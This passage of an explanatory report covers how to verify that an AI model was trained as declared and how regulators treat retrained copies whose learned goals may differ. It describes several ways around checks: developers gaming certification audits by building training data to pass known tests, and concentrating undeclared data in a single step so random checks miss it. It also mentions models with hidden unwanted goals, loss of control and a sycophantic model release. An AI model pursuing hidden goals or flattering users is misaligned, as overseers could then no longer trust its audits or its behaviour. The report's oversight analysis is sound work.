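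Once honest repeats match exactly, an auditor can find where a dishonest run went wrong. The trainer and the auditor each keep fingerprints of the weights at every checkpoint. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare fingerprints at the middle checkpoint, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons find the disputed interval, and a judge has to repeat only that part. But the auditor must first repeat the whole run, and the method made the original training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

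It also leaves the trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows which processor the auditor will use could try both directions for each borderline value and keep the model whose behaviour suits them best. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small, partly because such models differ less than models trained on the same data in different orders. That comparison is less reassuring for learned goals, which may depend on the data order.

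### Replay in 2026

Exact replay now works for a complete pretraining run of a small language model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step and get identical weights on Nvidia hardware, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Their software makes every machine add numbers in the same order. It also calculates each random number from the seed and a fixed position, so the result doesn't depend on how many machines share the work.

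The data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps were published so that many volunteers can each verify a small part of the run. Training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software. A successful replay shows that the declared data produced the model, but somebody still has to check the data for anything harmful.

The overhead is falling. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) got identical results from AMD and Nvidia processors for a model with eight billion parameters. Their software identifies sums that are exact in any order and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest. At the larger input sizes they tested, training steps took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer. The comparison between processors lasted only 200 steps, so it does not yet show that the method works on a full run.

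Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek built deterministic software for pretraining, post-training and everyday use, partly because it makes faults easier to trace. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, which could help close the gap left by Proof-of-Training-Data. With exact replay, a developer who lost an audited model could recreate it and the audit would still apply, but the replay would not show what other seeds produce.

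A verifier may not need to repeat the whole run. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use a program that runs alongside training, signs a record of every step and repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps. In tests on models of up to two billion parameters, with training split across processors, this lengthened training by at most 19 per cent. It reliably caught added data, which Choi and colleagues' test did not.

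Random checks work best against changes spread over many steps. If 500 steps are false, the chance that the checks miss all of them is 0.7 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the developer puts all the undeclared data into one step, the chance that the checks miss it is 99 per cent, although the developer may not be able to plant much in one step. The scheme also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the signing program.

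In principle, a cryptographic proof can show that every training step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call this impractical for large language models. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that rate, 50,000 steps would take about 17 months. Their own method proves only how the finished model performs on a test, without checking the training.

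### Is the deployed model the audited one?

Checking that a deployed model is the audited one is much simpler than verifying how it was trained. If the weights are public, the auditor can publish the audited file's fingerprint, and anyone can compare it with the fingerprint of their own copy. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to tie signed statements about the data, code and settings to that fingerprint, so that nobody can reuse the statements for a different file.

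Many commercial models run on the developer's own servers, where users see only the answers. The developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which shows that the committed weights produced it and reveals nothing else about them.

Such proofs are still slow. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main calculations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. That is fast enough for an occasional check but not for every reply. A trusted party with access to the weights could instead recalculate a sample of answers and compare them with the originals. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a model's outputs stay identical to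 the last bit when some conditions change, which would make such comparisons exact.

Confirming that the deployed model is the one that was audited provides only as much assurance as the audit itself. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can cheat without swapping models, by constructing training data so that a model honestly trained on them passes the audit and fails elsewhere. In one experiment, the model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, since the deployed model was the one that had passed. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable.

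Their remedy is to make the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, and to use data independent of both the model and its training. Liang and colleagues' protocol also puts the commitment before the choice of test data. The auditor needs fresh data for each audit, because a developer who has seen the old test can prepare the next model for it.

Fresh data would not have exposed the yellow-seekers, though, because new mazes from the training generator would contain no gems. Luck and colleagues guarantee only that a result holds for new examples from the same distribution as the audit data.

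## Do regulators and developers assess the product or the process that makes it?

Regulators usually assess both the product and the process, but they differ over what should happen when a developer retrains a model from a new seed or updates an existing one. Under European aviation guidance, developers should provide evidence about both the training recipe and the trained model. In the US, a medical-device manufacturer can get a retraining procedure approved in advance, but must then test every new version. For general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, much depends on the developer's own judgement of whether a new version is riskier. None of these schemes limits how often a recipe may produce a model with an unwanted goal.

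### Aviation asks about the recipe and the model

Aviation regulators have long judged software partly by how developers built it, because testing alone can't show that it is safe enough. On a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. So regulators also check that developers turned every requirement into code and tested the code against it.

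That method works less well for neural networks, because nobody writes the rules they follow. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency notes that requirements may not fully describe how a learned model will behave, and that the model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it (EASA, 2026).

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, gives non-binding guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. It lists numbered objectives for companies seeking approval, and three of them distinguish the training recipe from the trained model.

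Under EASA's objective LM-07-SL, the company should provide evidence that its training process is reproducible. EASA connects reproducibility with variance, which is how much the trained model would change if it were trained on a different sample of data. A very flexible network may fit chance patterns in one sample, so another sample would give a noticeably different network. The company can estimate the variance by training repeatedly on different subsets of the data.

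Under LM-11, the company should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA's main examples of disturbances are replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. It also names random initialisation, which the seed controls, as a possible source of instability. Under LM-12, the company should check that the finished model's output stays stable when the input changes slightly, for example through sensor noise, in all the conditions the system is meant for, including rare ones.

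A developer could satisfy all three objectives and still miss a difference in goals. Suppose a company trained 20 maze agents from different seeds and compared how often each one reached the yellow line. All 20 would do well, and the learning algorithm would look stable. The company would have to test the agents with gems too to discover that some follow colour and others follow shape. EASA's guidance on LM-11 does not specify how many runs to compare or which behaviours to compare them on. LM-07-SL would not apply to these agents because it covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the maze agents learned from reward.

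Another objective, LM-13, covers robustness. The company should test the model on inputs outside its intended conditions and on inputs chosen to make it fail. These tests could reveal what a particular agent does when it sees a gem, but only if someone thinks to include gems in them.

### A guarantee that moves from the recipe to the model

EASA also asks for a numerical guarantee, under objective LM-04. The generalisation gap, G, is the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. The company should state a bound of the form

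P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability is taken over all the training sets of a given size that the company might have collected. This makes it a claim about the recipe: at least a share 1 − δ of those training sets would give a model with a gap smaller than ε. EASA's example of such a bound is

G < √([d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. Suppose d is one million and δ is 0.05. With ten million examples, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points, which is no use to anyone. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

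EASA acknowledges that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large networks, and suggests that companies could, for now, use a large separate test set to get a bound that doesn't depend on the network's complexity. With 10,000 fresh examples, the margin of error is only about 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. But this bound applies only to the model tested, so the practical way to meet LM-04 replaces a claim about the recipe with a claim about one product. Both kinds of bound also concern average error on data like those used in development, so neither would reveal the problem with the gem.

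### New seeds and updates in aviation

Under the natural reading of EASA's objectives, a company that retrains a model from a new seed could reuse its analysis of the recipe but would have to repeat the tests of the trained model. It might also need new test data, because EASA warns that changing the training after seeing the test results may invalidate the test set, which is then no longer independent of the model.

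EASA's guidance treats updates more strictly. If a company trains an existing model further for a new task, it should meet all of the learning objectives again, from LM-01 to LM-15, which include the stability of the learning algorithm and the performance of the resulting model. Before reusing any trained model, the company should assess whether the model's intended behaviour and operating conditions match those of the new system. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service, because the guidance does not yet cover them.

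A company that buys in a model can rely on the supplier's documents for most of the objectives about training, including LM-11. If those documents are inadequate, the company has to meet the objectives itself, which would be difficult without the training data or the means to repeat the training. It should also deactivate any functions it doesn't use. This is straightforward when the functions are separate pieces of software, but much harder when they share the same weights in a large network.

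EASA is turning this guidance into rules, and its terms of reference for the work list Issue 02 as a basis. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to each part of aviation. EASA's list of its recent work for the September 2026 conference includes the first proposal but not the second.

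The list also includes a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present, so it would cover agents like those in the maze. The choice of what to compare across seeds also becomes more important, because agents trained by reward can differ in what they pursue as well as in accuracy.

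### Medicine approves the retraining procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before sale. A manufacturer that makes a significant change normally has to apply again, which is a burden if it wants to retrain a model every few months. US law now allows the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through an optional predetermined change control plan.

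The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version dated August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the result. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

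The manufacturer has to choose the tests and pass marks before it retrains anything. It should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. If each update may reduce accuracy by up to one percentage point from the previous version, then after five updates the device could be five points worse than the one the FDA reviewed, even though every update passed. A comparison with the original would reveal this decline.

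If a new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not release the version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. If a manufacturer trains from several seeds, these records would also show how often the recipe fails.

In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials described a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan for changing the system would allow retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) did not fall below set levels. If retraining made the system 20 per cent faster and the manufacturer found its accuracy statistically equivalent to before, it could release the new version without asking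 the FDA again. It would need a new application to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention that change.

The FDA approves a plan for making new versions but still expects each version to be tested. The manufacturer runs those tests, and the FDA does not intend to conduct another review of versions that follow the plan. The manufacturer generally needs new approval to change the plan itself.

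Under the FDA's approach, a model retrained from a new seed would go through the same tests as one retrained on new data, if the manufacturer's plan for changes allowed it. Without a plan, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the change was significant enough to require a new application. A model updated from its old weights follows the same route, so the FDA draws little distinction between updating a model and training it again from the start. It considers whether the manufacturer described the change in advance and whether the result passes the tests.

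The FDA is also more open than EASA to models that change in use. A plan can propose automatic updates, or different versions for different hospitals, although the FDA advises manufacturers to limit how far such updates can go. Each local version would be a separate product with its own weights, so testing one hospital's version would not establish how another's behaves.

This approach depends on knowing what to test. Testing only on familiar cameras would probably have missed the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of their eye-disease detector. The FDA asks for test data that represent the intended patients and settings. This reduces the problem for known cameras, but a manufacturer cannot collect images from a camera that doesn't exist yet.

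The methods are still developing. One aim of the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a research programme, is to find better ways to evaluate updated models. The British and Canadian regulators have agreed common principles with the FDA, and MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning enabled medical devices* links these to an earlier principle that manufacturers should monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. (The MHRA is the British regulator.)

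### A choice in European product law

EU law explicitly lets manufacturers of some ordinary products choose between the two kinds of assurance. A company that makes fuel pumps, for example, can have an independent body examine each pump, which the law calls unit verification. Alternatively, the independent body can examine one specimen of the design, approve the company's production quality system and inspect that system periodically.

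Under an intermediate option, the independent body approves the design and then tests a random sample from each batch. Its sampling plan must give a batch with 7 per cent defective pumps no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the plan allows no failures, the sample must contain at least 42 pumps. The equivalent for a training recipe would be 42 runs that all pass a perfect audit, and nearly one model in 14 from that recipe could still have the unwanted goal.

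### What counts as one model?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those that provide the most capable models. A company must know whether it has one model or two before it can tell which assessments it needs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission decides this. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

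The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run and to cover everything the same company does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning after release. An updated version is therefore legally the same model, however differently it behaves. A retrained copy would presumably be a new model, because it comes from another pretraining run.

This line is close to the one Chang and colleagues found in their jailbreak experiments, where models from one pretraining run shared most of their weak points and retrained copies did not. The Commission, however, drew it because companies develop models in many connected steps and it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The match is also imperfect, because new safety data changed the models' weak points more than a new pretraining run did, yet under the guidelines a model with new safety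 training is still the same model.

The guidelines mention distillation, in which a company trains one network to imitate another, among the steps that make models hard to separate. A distilled network may start from its own random weights. If it counts as a further development of the network it imitates, the two could legally be one model despite having different seeds.

Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks continuously throughout each model's life, even when an updated version counts as the same model. The classification matters more for how much earlier work they can reuse.

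The rule is different when another company modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the other company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵. The original developer could do the same additional training, and the result would still count as the old model.

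Computing power is a convenient threshold because it is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code uses a tiny fraction of the original computation, as did the single training step that broke Bakman and colleagues' fragile models.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted its chapter on the most capable models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Signatories agree to run light tests throughout a model's life at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before giving more users access.

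They also agree to do a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. They must repeat it when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. They need not redo any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

The Code lets a developer do less if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over the model. The existing model must qualify as a safe reference. It does so if it was on the market before the Code came out, or if it went through the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office received the report. The developer must also know the reference model well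 and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

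A developer whose model meets the conditions for a risk doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the model meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip some regular updates to its report. The developer must still carry out its own evaluations.

A retrained copy could qualify rather easily. It has the same design and safeguards as the original, and its benchmark scores should be close. Whether it meets the third condition depends on what the developer knows. A goal audit might show that the copy tends to behave differently, but a developer that hasn't audited the copy has no known difference to report. These conditions therefore give the least reassurance about differences that ordinary tests miss.

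The wording leaves room for a regulator to object that published evidence of differences between retrained copies is a reasonable ground for thinking the risk might be higher. A developer could reply that such evidence shows only that the copy may be different, not that it is more dangerous, since the original might be the worse of the two. The Code calls for developers to leave a margin for uncertainty, but no measurements exist for setting the size of that margin for a learned goal.

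The exemption makes more sense for risks that depend mainly on ability. A model that knows less biology than its predecessor is unlikely to be much more helpful to someone making a weapon. Loss of control also depends on the model's tendencies, which could differ between two equally able models.

### California leaves the threshold to developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which can include a model escaping its developer's control, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

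The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One developer could use a threshold based on computing power, while another could use benchmark scores or changes in behaviour. Each developer must follow its own framework and can be fined up to a million dollars for a violation, but it can choose a lenient threshold when it writes the framework.

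A retrained copy would most naturally count as a new model under SB 53, so the developer would have to issue a report summarising the assessments made under its framework. If that framework allowed the developer to rely on tests of the first copy, the law would not obviously require more.

### Developers' own triggers follow capability

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include new frontier models for outside users and significant changes in how people can use a model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it. They include small updates only when these bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

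Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. It defined this with two numerical thresholds, either of which was enough. The first was an improvement on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to at least four times as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. The second was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out the model's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy built around regular reports on the risks of its models.

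A retrained copy with the same abilities and a different goal would set off neither trigger. Under Anthropic's first condition, the increase in effective computing power would be about zero. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its existing safeguards covered the copy. The same is true of an update that changes a model's tendencies without making it more capable, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o that OpenAI released nine days after publishing its framework.

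Using capability as the trigger makes sense because the frameworks grew out of concern about what models could help people do, and a model that can't do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. The argument weakens as models become more capable, because once a model could do serious harm, the developer is relying on its safeguards and its goals. An unchanged capability score is no evidence that the goals are unchanged.

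Developers sometimes test more than their policies require. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither of Anthropic's conditions for a new assessment, but Anthropic tested it anyway. A voluntary test can provide the same evidence as a required one, but outsiders can't count on the developer to repeat it for the next version.

### Is training like manufacturing?

People who favor certifying the process often compare it to manufacturing. A carmaker crash-tests a few cars and relies on the factory to make the others alike. They argue that regulators who accept this for cars could also accept a well-tested training recipe for models.

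Certifying the process works for cars because variation between them is small and inspectors can measure it. Suppose a lathe cuts shafts that should be 10 millimetres thick, and a shaft fails if it is off by more than 0.05 millimetres. An inspector measures 30 shafts and finds a mean of 10 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a faulty shaft would be more than five standard deviations from the mean. If the thicknesses follow a normal distribution, about one shaft in 1.7 million will be faulty.

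The inspector learns about very rare faults from 30 good shafts because each measurement shows how close a shaft came to failing. An audit that only passes or fails a model does not show how close the model came to failing. If 30 models from one recipe all passed a perfect goal audit, up to 9.5 per cent of the recipe's models could still have the unwanted goal, at 95 per cent confidence.

Some properties of models, such as the jailbreak success rate, vary moderately between training runs, much as the thickness of a shaft varies between parts. A developer could estimate the spread from a dozen or so runs. Goals are harder to estimate this way, even if an auditor measures them as a rate, such as how often an agent prefers yellow. On some tests the maze agents split into opposing groups, and measuring a few dozen of them would not have predicted the one odd agent among 512.

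Factories also have gauges they can trust, because an inspector can check a doubtful one against a block of known thickness. The nearest equivalent for a goal audit is to try it on a model with a planted goal, but auditors' success in these tests has varied greatly with how the researchers planted the goal.

The analogy may also compare the wrong things. A factory makes many cars from one design, much as a developer makes many almost perfect copies of one set of weights. Training is closer to design than to production, because it determines how every copy will behave. On this view, a retrained model is a new design from the same design office, and regulators don't usually approve a new design just because the office's last one was good. In European aviation, a manufacturer needs approval as a design organisation, but each type of aircraft it designs still needs its own certificate.

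The comparison with design is also imperfect, because engineers make new decisions when they design a second aircraft, while a developer who reruns a recipe makes none. Two models from the same recipe will usually have far more in common than two aircraft do. The developer has good reason to expect most of the first model's properties to return, but less reason to expect the return of a property that the recipe left to chance.

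Vaccines may be a better comparison than cars or aircraft. Manufacturers grow many of them in living cells, which vary from batch to batch even when nobody changes the procedure. Regulators therefore license the process and also require tests on each batch before release. A manufacturer that changes the process has to show that the new product is comparable with the old. These tests are possible because laboratories can compare a vaccine's potency with that of a reference sample of known strength, whereas auditors of a trained model have no such sample for a goal that arose by accident.
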